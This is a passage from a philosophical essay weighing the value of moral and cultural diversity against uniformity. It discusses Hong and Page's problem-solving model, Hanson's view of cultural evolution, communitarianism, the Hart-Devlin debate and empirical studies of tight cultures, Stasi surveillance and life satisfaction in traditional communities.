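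Finally, people benefit when their commitments fit them. Some thrive in a fight, others in looking after people or in solitary work. This is a good reason to let people choose their own causes, but it gives little reason to think they have chosen correctly. Nguyen acknowledges a similar worry.

The plagiarism case also shows a drawback of variety, because a student who is expelled has a fair complaint if her friend gets a warning for the same offence. Nguyen and Bailey, following the historian Lorraine Daston, suggest that the desire for consistency comes from bureaucracies, but the expelled student has her own reason to want it. *The Advantages of Moral Diversity* also defends communities whose members have different priorities, but it accepts that unchecked moral diversity can end in chaos and relies on shared general principles to prevent that.

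Some of these arguments count more against uniformity than others. Nguyen and Bailey mention professional codes, which require lawyers to keep their clients' secrets and engineers to report dangers to the public. People with the same character could follow either code, depending on their job. Huxley's castes divide the work thoroughly, even though the people within each caste are alike. Exploring new moral ideas is harder to combine with enforced sameness, because no planner can assign someone an idea that nobody has had yet.

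### Hedging between values

A society that does not know which moral outlook is right can also reduce the risk of choosing wrongly by allowing several. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) writes that we should act as though we have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a state of society in which catastrophe is very unlikely, many moral outlooks can flourish and many futures are still open. Here variety matters because it helps people reach a good future, whereas on the Saturation View it is part of what makes the future good.

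An invented example shows when hedging is useful. A society has 100 units of resources and two candidates for what makes a future good, knowledge and serenity. Exactly one is right, both are equally likely, and any resources spent on the wrong one are wasted. The society can have a uniform future, in which everyone pursues knowledge, or a divided one, in which half the resources go to each candidate.

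Let v(x) be the value of spending x units on the right candidate, with v(0) = 0. The uniform future spends all 100 units on one candidate, which has an even chance of being the right one, so its expected value is ½ × v(100). The divided future spends 50 units on each candidate, so its value is v(50) whichever one is right.

| How value grows with resources | Uniform future (expected) | Divided future |
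|---|---|---|
| In proportion: v(x) = x | 50 | 50 |
| More and more slowly: v(x) = 10√x | 50 | 70.7 |
| Faster and faster: v(x) = x²/100 | 50 | 25 |

If value rises in proportion to resources, the two futures are equally good in expectation. A utilitarian who thinks a second happy planet adds as much as the first would be indifferent between them, unless she particularly wanted to avoid ending up with nothing. Her indifference also depends on the odds being even. If the odds on knowledge rise to 60 per cent, the uniform future is worth 60 and the divided one still 50, so she should devote everything to knowledge.

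When each added unit produces less value than the last, it is better to divide the units. At 60 per cent odds on knowledge, the best plan gives it about 69 units and serenity about 31, for an expected value of 72. At 90 per cent, the best plan gives knowledge nearly 99 units and serenity just over 1. If each added unit produces more value than the last, as might happen if great discoveries needed an enormous concentration of effort, dividing the units is a mistake.

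A society can also hedge without containing different kinds of people, since everyone could study in the morning and meditate in the afternoon. Hedging is a reason for people to live differently only if a pursuit is worth much more to those who give their whole lives to it.

The example leaves out learning. If people can find out which candidate is right only by trying both, the divided society may eventually move all its resources to the right one, while the uniform society still has an even chance of wasting everything. Dividing resources would then be better even when value rises in proportion to resources, as long as the early choices can still be reversed.

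### Teams that get stuck in different places

In *Making the Difference*, the social scientist Scott Page makes the bolder claim that variety improves problem solving because people combine their different tools, not because it spreads risk as an investor does. The best-known support for this is a model in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

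They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 random values between 0 and 100, arranged in a circle. Each problem solver, or agent, follows a rule made of three numbers. An agent with the rule 1, 4, 11 looks one place ahead, then four, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of the three places has one. In a team, each agent starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when none of them can find a higher value.

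Hong and Page ranked every possible rule by how well it did alone. They then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, with rules that looked up to 12 places ahead, the random teams averaged 94.5 and the best teams 92.6. With rules that looked up to 20 places ahead, the gap was wider, with averages of 96.1 and 93.5. The best rules were similar, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. The rules also differed very little in ability. In a typical run the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so the random team was more varied but only slightly less skilled.

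They also proved that a large enough random team will beat an equally large team of the best agents drawn from a much larger pool. The theorem assumes that agents never make a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that whenever one gets stuck short of it another can improve on the result, and that there is a single best agent.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the theorem fails if two solutions can be equally good, and that it is trivial once repaired. She explains the proof with six agents and a die, where each throw adds a copy of one agent. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six, who together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will produce so many copies of the best agent that the best fifty are all copies of her, and they get stuck wherever she does. The result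 gives employers no guidance, because they don't choose staff from large numbers of identical candidates.

Thompson also reproduced the simulation. When she built teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about. She added that one could call the same measure "hostility" and conclude that team members should hate each other.

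*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and reaches what seems the fairest conclusion, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

Thompson's complaint about clones is weaker when applied to a society of Identicals, who really are copies of one problem solver. If none of them can get past a mistake, adding more of them will not help. But even Identicals could divide the work by starting in different places, and the model does not allow this.

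In the model, all agents also score solutions the same way. People who disagree about how to live often disagree about what counts as a better life, so even a successful version of the result would help them more in choosing means than in choosing ends. Hong and Page specify that by diversity they mean differences in how people think about problems. Groups with more varied backgrounds often have more conflict and less trust, and the model leaves out communication.

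### Why Hanson wants many cultures

Mill believed that the nations of Europe had kept improving because they were so unlike one another. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave the podcaster Ivan a more general argument for variety between societies in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. He thinks humans owe their success to cultural evolution, in which people copy one another and habits that help their group survive and grow become more common.

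Some habits can vary from person to person within a culture, so a good one can spread by imitation. Others, such as rules about marriage, apply to everybody. Hanson compares these to a company's paperwork rules, which an employee cannot change on her own. Such rules improve mainly when companies have different rules and those with better ones outlast the rest. He says that industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones, and that more of today's species descend from fragmented habitats such as reefs and rivers than from large open ones, though he could not recall how large the biological effect was. Ivan objected that cultures are less separate from one another than species are, since a finance department may learn more from finance departments elsewhere than from its own company's engineers.

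Hanson estimates that in 1700 there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them close to starvation. A village that adopted a harmful custom shrank, and its neighbours absorbed it. Governments then merged these cultures into a hundred or two hundred nations, whose elites now resemble one another worldwide. Rich and peaceful cultures rarely die out, so bad customs last longer. Customs also have to adapt much faster, because the world economy now doubles in less than 20 years instead of about a thousand. Hanson expects a decline like that of the Roman Empire.

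Each step is open to dispute. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* presents evidence that cultures are becoming more different. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson's interviewer agrees that the modern monoculture is badly adapted but doubts a premise of Hanson's forecast, that a shrinking population would stop innovation.

A culture can also survive without being good to live in. Hanson thinks groups like the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) may come to dominate because they double in number about every 20 years. He respects them but regrets that they do not value open inquiry, which he prizes most in his own culture. In Mill's experiments, people judge a way of life by how well it goes for those who live it, whereas Hanson's process selects whatever lasts and multiplies. In 1700 that process worked largely through famine and war.

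Hanson's argument may also permit a great deal of sameness inside each culture. He needs many societies with different basic rules, but each could hold its own members strictly to its rules. Each might even have to, because, as *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out, the children of new communities will join the mainstream unless those communities are very insular. A defender of freedom would object to this strictness on the children's behalf, as she could for the beekeepers' children.

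### If people already knew the best life

Anyone who thinks variety is useful can challenge a ruler who says that his people have found the best way to live and need no more experiments. If his state has suppressed every alternative for generations, it has destroyed most of the evidence that could support his claim. He would also have to show that the best way to live will stay the best, since a way of life that suits one climate or technology may fail in another.

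A defender of uniformity might be able to answer the view that variety is useful. If people knew which life was best and nothing threatened it, they would have no reason to hedge, and people who tried other ways of living would find nothing better. They might still need both surgeons and farmers, but people of the same character could do those jobs. Anyone whose temperament did not suit that life would still have a complaint. But if everyone had the same temperament, a person who values variety only for its usefulness would have no objection left to everyone living the same life.

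## The view that a shared way of life is good for its members

The beekeepers might complain that everyone so far has treated their similarity as harmless at best. They could say that living alike is part of why their lives go well.

A rule that binds everyone can give each person something she wants but cannot get by choosing alone. Suppose a town's shops close on a common day of rest, and every household can count on finding its friends at home. If each resident picked her own day off, she would have as much leisure but fewer people to spend it with. Without a rule, a shopkeeper who opens on the common day may do good business, and then her rivals have to open too or lose customers. People who expect their neighbours to eat, dress and worship as they do can make a similar case about trust, or about raising children in a village where any adult may correct them.

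### Aims that nobody chose

The day of rest shows only that conformity can be useful. Communitarians go further and argue that people get their aims, and much of their sense of who they are, from communities they did not choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism*, the modern version began as a reaction to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Critics such as Alasdair MacIntyre, Michael Sandel and Charles Taylor disputed his assumption that a government's main task is to distribute fairly what individuals need to lead freely chosen lives. However, the encyclopedia's *Notes to Communitarianism* quotes MacIntyre denying that he was ever a communitarian, and adds that Taylor has identified himself as a liberal.

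Sandel observed that people think of themselves as members of a particular family or nation, and that they mostly acquired these ties while growing up. People don't choose to love their parents, and it would be odd to say that they should. If a commitment were valuable only if someone had chosen it, there would be something wrong with a daughter's love for her parents. Taylor made the related point that people learn their standards for ranking aims from those around them rather than inventing them.

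MacIntyre holds that a person can decide what to do only if she knows which stories she is part of. A woman who takes over her mother's forge inherits customers, debts and an idea of what good ironwork is. She may later reject some of what her mother did, but she has to start from it.

Communitarians also answer Mill, who thought that people who follow custom leave their best faculties unused. They point out that people walk, dress, talk and play games by habit and usually deliberate only when something goes wrong, so a life full of unexamined custom is an ordinary human life.

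The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka accepts that a culture supplies the range of things worth doing, but he thinks people can still choose within that range. He asks only that they be able to re-examine any attachment, including those they never chose, if they need to, as a wife might if her community's idea of a good wife oppresses her. This answers most of what Sandel said. Communitarians can reply that people cannot give up some attachments without serious psychological damage. Even if they are right, people may have other good reasons to want liberal rights. The remaining disagreement is about priorities. People have an interest in both belonging to a decent community and choosing how to live, and communitarians deny that choice automatically takes priority when the two conflict.

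None of this requires people to be alike. Few things shape a person as much as her family does, yet sisters often turn out very different. People who share an aim may also have to do different things to achieve it. For example, a village that wants to feed itself needs a miller as well as farmers.

### When a tradition dissolves

MacIntyre began *After Virtue* by imagining that rioters destroy the laboratories and kill the scientists. Later generations piece science together from charred pages and use its terms without the theories that gave them meaning. He thought something similar had happened to morality. People still talk about duty and virtue, but they have lost the traditions in which those words made sense, so their arguments never end. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he thought the vast majority of people in the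 modern world lack both a meaningful sense of purpose and any genuine community.

Taylor was more concerned with what this is like for the person. Someone who loses the framework she has lived by is disoriented, and can no longer say where she stands on many things that matter. This would be bad for her on all the main theories of well-being, since it is distressing, frustrates her desires and damages her understanding of her own life. The loss is also hard to compensate for. A man who leaves a dying village may earn a good wage elsewhere, but he will no longer live among people who remember his grandfather.

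But MacIntyre's claim about the "vast majority" is sweeping, and many people in modern cities find purpose in their work, their children or their church. He and his allies also had trouble describing a better society. His ideal was a close-knit local community whose members simply take up the roles it gives them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as ill suited to large industrial countries. Michael Walzer, another of Rawls's critics, suggested that the Indian caste system might be just by its own standards, but few readers found this appealing.

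### Devlin on what holds a society together

The English judge Patrick Devlin thought that a whole society could dissolve in this way. In 1957 the government's Wolfenden Committee recommended that sex between consenting men in private should no longer be a crime, reasoning that some private morality is "not the law's business". Devlin attacked this principle in a lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), but offered no opinion on the recommendation itself. His argument has four steps.

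1. People form a society because they share ideas about politics and about how to live.
2. If they lose their fundamental agreement about good and evil, the society will disintegrate.
3. A society may use the law to protect anything essential to its existence, which is why it punishes treason.
4. It may therefore use the law to protect its common morality, and no kind of private conduct is exempt in principle.

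Devlin's main example was monogamy. The English had adopted it because it was Christian, but he thought non-Christians had to accept it too, because it had become part of the structure of the society they shared. Proving that polygamy was better would not exempt anyone from it. By the same reasoning, a polygamous society could presumably punish people who insisted on monogamy. So Devlin defended common moralities because they hold people together, more or less regardless of their content.

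He proposed identifying a society's morality by asking what any 12 jurors would agree was immoral after discussion. Their judgement might be based largely on feeling, and he took deep and genuine disgust as a good sign that they were near the limit of their tolerance.

Devlin knew that one man who gets drunk at home every night does society no harm. But he asked what society would be like if a quarter or half of the population did the same, and he denied that anyone could fix in advance how many people it would take before the state may step in. *Legislating Morality* (2012) interprets him as saying that a single immoral act, like a single act of treason, may do no damage but belongs to a type that could. This reading makes his claim easier to defend but also very broad, since almost any departure from custom, including a new religion, could weaken a common morality if enough people took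 it up.

### Hart's reply

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He doubted that a society is always justified in doing what it must to survive. He thought it might be better for a society to disintegrate if its members were mainly devoted to persecuting a racial or religious minority, or if they could preserve it only by hideous tortures. Hart also distinguished positive morality, which a group accepts, from critical morality, the general principles anyone can use to judge what a group accepts. Some societies punished relationships between black and white people and thought it right to do so. Their approval was part of their positive morality, but it does not show that the punishment was justified.

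Hart's best-known objection was that Devlin had no evidence for the second step. Societies have changed their sexual morality many times without collapsing. Devlin would need no evidence if he defined a society as its present morality, but then any moral change would replace one society with another by definition, and nobody would have a reason to fear it. Hart later suggested that people who cannot show that society will disintegrate tend to fall back on the claim that a majority may protect a moral environment it values. This is closer to what communitarians believe, but it is a claim about what the majority would like to keep, and a minority can ask why that preference should outweigh its freedom.

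Hart had seen in a recent case what enforcing common morality might involve. In 1961 the House of Lords, then the highest court in England, upheld the conviction of a man named Shaw for "conspiracy to corrupt public morals" because he had published a directory of prostitutes. Hart objected that a jury could now decide after the event that almost anything people did together was immoral and therefore criminal. Even someone anxious to obey the law would have to guess what a jury would consider immoral.

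For a time Hart seemed to have won. About two decades after the debate, Feinberg, in *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, expected most readers to conclude that nobody could rescue the disintegration thesis, though he thought Devlin's attack on Hart's own views was vigorous. Opinion has since shifted. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, counts well over half the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on Hart's book as believing that Devlin had the better of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law* mentions that Lukes and a co-author defended a related argument by the sociologist Émile Durkheim as at least partly an empirical claim.

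Devlin was surely right that a society could not last long unless its members broadly agreed that murder, theft and fraud are wrong. But people who live very differently can agree about these things. After England and Wales legalised private sex between men over 21 in 1967, people there still agreed that murder was wrong. A society's need for some common morality is therefore a weak reason for making everyone live alike.

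### Harmony without sameness

Confucian thinkers value a common order at least as much as Devlin did, but their classics distinguish harmony (*he*) from sameness (*tong*). In the *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to Confucius and his followers, the gentleman seeks harmony rather than sameness, while the petty man does the reverse.

The *Zuo Commentary*, a chronicle that Confucians adopted as a classic, distinguishes harmony from agreement in a conversation set in 522 BC. The ruler of the state of Qi says that one of his courtiers is in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying replies that the courtier merely agrees with him. Yan Ying compares harmony to a good broth, which a cook makes by balancing vinegar, salt and plums with the fish and meat. Nobody, he says, would want to eat water seasoned with more water. Similarly, if the ruler approves of a flawed plan, a good minister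 improves it by pointing out the flaw.

The *Classic of Filial Piety* requires a son to argue with his father when his father is about to do wrong, so a son who always agrees fails in his duty. An outsider might still find a Confucian society uniform, because everyone mourns their parents by the same rites and defers to others according to rank. The Confucians' rivals, the followers of Mozi, came closer to recommending sameness. They thought people fought because each had his own idea of what was right, and they wanted everyone to adopt the judgements of their superiors.

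This distinction lets a defender of a shared way of life object to enforced sameness without claiming that difference is good in itself. People should differ because their society would be worse if they didn't, just as a broth would be worse if its ingredients were all the same. But a cook also leaves out whatever he thinks would spoil the broth, and a ruler who sees himself as the cook may exclude many people for the same reason. After China's leaders made "harmonious society" an official slogan in the 2000s, internet users joked that censors had "harmonised" the posts they deleted. Yan Ying would have had reason to object to this use of harmony, because he was telling a ruler to keep people around him who disagreed.

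### The vice of singularity

The moralists who condemned singularity in early modern England accused people of following their "private fancy and vanity", a phrase Kahane takes from the historian Keith Thomas. Shakespeare made comedy out of the vice in *Twelfth Night*. A forged letter tells the steward Malvolio to put himself "into the trick of singularity", and he appears before his mistress in yellow stockings, smiling constantly, convinced she will love him for it. His enemies lock him in a dark room as a madman.

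The moralists thought a person who wanted to stand out was vain, so they did not believe they were denying anyone something good. Their view should make modern readers, who have been told since childhood to be themselves, less confident in their reaction to the Identicals. A preacher of 1600 might have been less troubled by a whole population that agreed about everything, provided it agreed on the right things.

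Kahane replies that nobody would have needed to warn people against a wish that was rare or weak. A few people admitted to it, including the writer Margaret Cavendish, who said she "always took delight in a singularity". This is good evidence that people had the wish, but it does not show that fulfilling it was good for them, since the same preachers warned just as often against gluttony. The history does not show that conformity was good for them either, because sermons record what the preachers admired, and people with high rank or settled religious opinions had their own reasons to dislike anyone who dressed or prayed differently.

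### What defenders grant and what they deny

Most defenders of shared traditions agree that persecution is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little debate about core human rights, such as freedom from slavery, torture and systematic racial discrimination, and adds that communitarians never seriously planned to abolish liberal rights. Devlin wanted as much individual freedom as the integrity of society allowed. He thought the law should respect privacy as far as possible and be slow to act on new moral questions, because what people will tolerate changes from one generation to the next.

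But Devlin's limited concessions still allowed what a gay man in 1959 could fairly have called persecution. If a society looked calmly at homosexuality and genuinely found its mere presence an offence, he did not see how anyone could deny it the right to "eradicate" the practice.

These defenders need not accept Kahane's claim that being different is good for the person who is different. On their view, a farmer gains from farming well and from having neighbours who recognise good farming. If she farms in a way that nobody else does, she gains only if her way is better or suits her better, not because it is hers alone.

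Kahane and communitarians may disagree less in practice than they seem to. Kahane remarks that people often become distinctive by combining common activities in an unusual way. For example, few others may have cooked the same dish, seen the same film and solved the same chess puzzle. A villager could do much the same with the local songs, crafts and feast days. They would still disagree about whether she benefits from her particular combination, as Kahane would say, or from the songs and feasts themselves, as a communitarian would.

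### States that destroy traditions

Totalitarian states are poor examples of a shared tradition because they break up the groups that pass one on. People learn a way of life from their parents, their congregation and the associations they join, and a ruler who wants total loyalty sees these as competitors. In 1933 the Nazis abolished the free trade unions and began forcing young people's clubs into the Hitler Youth. Soviet officials closed churches and celebrated Pavlik Morozov, a boy who had supposedly denounced his own father. In Mao's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards set out to destroy old customs and old ideas, and some children turned against their parents. Huxley imagined a similar break with the family in *Brave New World*, where citizens have no families and consider "mother" a dirty word.

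The subjects of these regimes may act alike, but they have lost many of the ties that Sandel and Taylor thought most important. A communitarian can therefore condemn the regimes without appealing to the value of difference.

A state can leave families and congregations intact and still be at fault. Since 2021 the Taliban have kept Afghan girls out of secondary school in the name of religion and custom. To object to the ban, a defender of tradition has to consider what it does to the girls, not only whether the tradition survives.

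### One who belongs and one who does not

Anna and Jakob are an invented sister and brother from a strict farming village whose members work, pray and eat together. Anna spent two years in a city, disliked it and came home. She was free to stay away, so by Elster's test her wish to live in the village is not a product of necessity. She shares her neighbours' beliefs, enjoys her work and is seldom lonely. A hedonist and a desire theorist would say that she is doing well, and an objective list theorist would probably agree, though he might think her life would be better if she had read more. If she lived by the same rules alone in a flat, she would lose most of what she loves, because those are things people do together.

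The communitarian view explains Anna's life better than rival views do. But most of her neighbours never left, so their contentment is weaker evidence than hers. We would need surveys and fieldwork to learn how often people in such communities flourish.

Jakob is gay, which the village considers a sin. He loves the hymns, the harvest and his parents as much as Anna does. If he stays, he has to hide or live alone. If he leaves, he loses nearly everyone he knows and, if Taylor is right, may lose his bearings as well. The more communitarians are right about what makes Anna's life good, the more Jakob stands to lose. His sexuality may also be as much a part of him as his upbringing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that gay activists could use the communitarians' own argument to make that claim. If so, he cannot give up either attachment, and his neighbours' condemnation prevents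 him from keeping both.

A defender might say that Jakob's loss is necessary for what Anna and the others have, but that would be true only if their way of life depended on his conforming. Anna would live this way without being threatened. She does need company, so enforcement helps her only if it keeps people who would otherwise leave. A common day of rest can survive two or three open shops, though perhaps not 50. Similarly, Anna could still sing the same hymns with the same people if they let Jakob live openly among them. She might dislike the change, but her loss would be much smaller than his is now.

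The villagers could also change their minds without giving up their tradition. MacIntyre thought of a living tradition as an argument over generations about what is good in it. If the elders allow that argument, Jakob may find a place in the village while the harvest and the hymns go on as before. If they punish anyone who starts it, he can only hide or leave, and it then matters a great deal whether he has a real right to leave.

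## What studies of conformist societies show

Anna and Jakob are invented, so we can't tell from them how many people in real villages resemble each of them. Psychologists and economists have studied how people fare under strict norms, secret police and old customs, mostly by asking them how satisfied or distressed they felt. The answers matter most to hedonists and desire theorists, since Kahane thinks an Identical could lack something without feeling any worse.

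### Strict norms

In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), the psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a culture tight if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if it has weak norms and more tolerance. She cites an older comparison of 21 traditional societies, which put the Hutterites among the tightest and the Kung of southern Africa among the loosest. With a large international team, she extended the idea to modern nations.

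The team surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations, about half of them students. Participants rated their agreement with six statements, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms". National scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with higher scores indicating tighter norms. The United States scored 5.1, and Norway scored 9.5, higher than Japan. Participants also judged whether 12 kinds of behaviour, including singing, flirting and arguing, were appropriate in 15 places, from a bus to a funeral. People in tighter nations tended to approve of fewer of these combinations.

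Tight nations differed from loose ones in many other ways, even after the team allowed for national wealth. Tightness correlated with autocratic rule (0.47), food deprivation (0.52) and weekly attendance at religious services (0.54), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Tight nations also had fewer murders.

The samples did not represent whole nations, and most came from one or two cities. The score also measures how strict people think their country's norms are, which is closer to conformity than to uniformity. Even on strictness, only about 13 per cent of the variation in people's ratings was between nations, and the rest was between people in the same nation.

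Harrington, Boski and Gelfand (2015), in *Culture and National Well-Being*, used these scores to ask whether tight nations do worse. They suspected that both extremes would. Too many rules leave people little choice, while too few make other people hard to predict. They combined eight national statistics into one index of well-being, including happiness, chronic low-level depression, suicide, life expectancy and income per head, and compared two models for 32 nations:

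straight line: W = a + bT

curve: W = a + bT + cT²

A straight line relating tightness to the well-being index explained only 1 per cent of the variation between nations, while a curve explained 47 per cent. On the curve, well-being rose with tightness up to a point and then fell, so nations in the middle did best. For happiness alone, the curve explained 21 per cent, but this result was only marginally significant after controlling for income inequality and individualism.

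The evidence that people can have too few shared rules, which a communitarian might welcome, is weak. Harrington and colleagues counted average income as one of the eight outcomes and did not control for it. Nations at both extremes were poorer, which could by itself explain much of their lower life expectancy. The three loosest nations were Ukraine, Estonia and Hungary, all of which had come out of communist rule little more than a decade before Gelfand's team surveyed them. Harrington and colleagues describe Ukraine as having slid into corruption and lawlessness after the Soviet Union broke up. People there may have been suffering from the collapse of a regime and an economy rather than from too much tolerance. With only 32 points on the graph, a few such countries can make a straight-line relationship look curved.

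*Social Justice and Social Order* seems to provide a second confirmation, reporting the same kind of curve for national income per head and economic competitiveness in 2003. But it relies on the same tightness scores as the earlier result, so any fault in them would affect both.

### Autonomy and distress

People can live under firm norms and still run their own lives. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.47 between cultural looseness and an index of autonomy, so the two measures share only about a fifth of their variation (0.47² ≈ 0.22). A defender of freedom therefore needs evidence about autonomy itself.

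In *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*, Fischer and Boer (2011) pooled published results from 420,599 people in 63 societies who had completed standard questionnaires on general distress, anxiety or burnout at work. They excluded psychiatric samples. They chose questions about symptoms, such as poor sleep and exhaustion, partly because Westerners may be more willing than others to call themselves happy. They compared each country's average with its wealth and with an index of individualism.

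When Fischer and Boer considered wealth and individualism together, people in more individualist countries reported less distress on all the measures, and wealth made no consistent difference. The average burnout score was 35 out of 100, and a country roughly one standard deviation higher in individualism scored about four points lower than an equally wealthy country. Fischer and Boer conclude that money helps mainly by giving people more autonomy.

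They acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of individualism accounts for the lower distress. Their index combines three existing measures, and one of these, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's scale of survival versus well-being, is partly based on how happy people say they are. To some extent, then, they may be predicting low distress from happiness. Many of the original samples were also unrepresentative, and a comparison between countries cannot show whether giving a person more choice would make them feel better.

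On the questionnaire about general distress, people in the most collectivist societies did worse as individualism increased, which complicates the case for freedom. Distress fell with rising individualism only among more individualist countries, and this benefit levelled off in the most individualist ones. Fischer and Boer did not find this pattern for burnout, so it may not be reliable. If it is real, it fits Taylor's concern about people who lose the framework they have lived by. As a village's customs weaken, its young people may lose support before they gain many new ways to live.

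### Informers in East Germany

East Germany provides better evidence about coercion because some parts of the country had more informers than others. By the 1980s, about one in a hundred East Germans worked secretly for the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on their colleagues, neighbours and friends.

Simply comparing places with many and few informers would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more where people were already discontented. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) address this problem in two steps in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*.

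1. They compare neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government made nearly all policy, so life on both sides should have been much the same. But each district had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited far more informers than others.
2. They estimate a county's surveillance from the average in the rest of its district. This isolates the part that came from the district office's general strategy, and leaves out anything the office did because of trouble in that particular county.

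After reunification, people were worse off in East German counties that had had more informers. Where the density of informers had been one standard deviation higher, or more than a third of the average density, people's trust in strangers was a tenth of a standard deviation lower. They earned 84 euros a month less and spent more of their time unemployed. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote.

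Stasi surveillance reduced any one person's trust only slightly, but the effect outlasted the regime. This supports the view that coercion harms people. Communitarians also have reason to object to the surveillance, since neighbours who suspect each other cannot share much of a way of life. The study assumes that counties on either side of a border would otherwise have been alike. It also compares heavier with lighter surveillance inside one dictatorship, so it cannot show how much better off East Germans would have been without the Stasi.

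The study also did not measure how alike people were. Fear of informers may have made East Germans behave more uniformly in public, or they may have behaved much the same in every county and only trusted one another less where informers were more common. In either case, Lichter and colleagues can explain the damage by betrayal and suspicion, without assuming that anyone suffered from being like their neighbours.

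### Satisfaction in traditional communities

Many members of small traditional communities report being satisfied with their lives, which might not be expected if sameness made people miserable. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) describes 2,966 interviews with Indigenous peoples and other rural communities at 19 sites on five continents. People rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.8, although most sites had an estimated income of less than $1,000 a person a year. Four sites averaged above 8. In the Gallup World Poll, only countries with a national income above $40,000 a person averaged more than 7.

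The comparison with Gallup makes the villages look somewhat better than it should. Gallup asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder, and people give higher answers when asked directly how satisfied they are, as the villagers were. The difference has usually been between 0.3 and 0.6 points, but it was about a full point in the most recent data. Even after adjusting for this, some of the villages would still score well above what their incomes would suggest.

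Others were less contented, and one site averaged 5.1. Household wealth alone explained 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers, while a model that also included their village explained 35 per cent. Galbraith and colleagues did not establish what about the villages made the difference, but they suggest social support, trust and freedom, among other things.

Other studies had mixed results. *Happy without money* found the highest satisfaction in the communities that used money least, but its data came from only two countries. *Happy just because* found that people in three Indigenous societies were only slightly above neutral, and that those who were satisfied often gave no detailed reason. It also warns that researchers who ask about happiness may be exporting a Western idea of it.

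In the best-known work on traditional peoples, the psychologist Robert Biswas-Diener and his colleagues studied the Amish in the United States, the Inughuit of northern Greenland and the Maasai of Kenya. According to *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, all three groups reported generally high happiness and satisfaction, and the most traditional Maasai were the most satisfied.

The evidence doesn't justify treating these peoples as three examples of a uniform society. Gelfand cites research finding that farming societies, which need a lot of coordination to grow crops, raised their children strictly, while hunting and fishing peoples such as the Inuit were lenient and had children who conformed less. The Inughuit are Inuit hunters, so they may be much less strict than the Amish. Galbraith's 19 sites may not be uniform societies either. His team chose them to study climate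 change, and they include farmers, herders, fishers and foragers. Nobody measured how strict the communities were or how much their members differed.

The Amish come closest to Anna's village. They choose baptism as young adults, and those who decline or later leave are not living in the community when a researcher arrives, so a survey would find Anna but might miss Jakob, who had moved to the city. High satisfaction among the people who remain shows that many can live well under strict rules. To judge the rules, researchers would also have to find those who left, and ask those who stayed because they would have lost their families by leaving.

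### Whether people everywhere want to be different

Satisfied villagers may still want to stand out in some way. If they do, that would weaken the charge that individuality is just a Western concern. It would matter even more to desire theorists, who can object to sameness only if it frustrates something people want.

The American psychologist Marilynn Brewer proposed in 1991 that everyone has two competing needs, one to belong and one to be distinct. People in a crowd of strangers want something to set them apart, and people who feel too isolated look for company. Her optimal distinctiveness theory holds that people are most comfortable in groups large enough to give them company but small enough to distinguish them from everyone else.

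If Brewer is right, a Hutterite woman can satisfy much of her need to be distinct by being a Hutterite. Her clothes match her sisters' but set her apart in any town she visits. This might help explain why members of strict sects can be content. It also suggests that a uniform colony in a varied country is less of a problem than a uniform world, which would have no outsiders to differ from. But belonging to a distinctive group gives her little of what Kahane means by individuality.

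Heejung Kim and Hazel Markus argued in 1999 that people in different cultures disagree about whether it is good to be different. In one experiment, a researcher at San Francisco airport offered travellers a choice of five pens in return for filling in a questionnaire. The pens came in two colours, one less common than the other. About three quarters of the European Americans took a pen of the less common colour, but fewer than a third of the East Asians did. Kim and Markus thought the two groups had learned to like different things, with Americans associating rarity with freedom and East Asians associating it with deviance.

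The experiment involved only a few dozen travellers and a very small decision. In 2008, Toshio Yamagishi and two colleagues showed that people might have been choosing out of politeness, since someone who takes the only orange pen leaves none for the next person. They asked Japanese and American students what they would do in several versions of the situation. The gap between the two groups largely disappeared once the students knew whether anybody else still had to choose. When they were the last to choose, or were buying the pen in a shop, students from both countries tended to prefer the rarer one. Many people who conform in public may therefore like unusual things as much as anyone else, but take more care not to offend.

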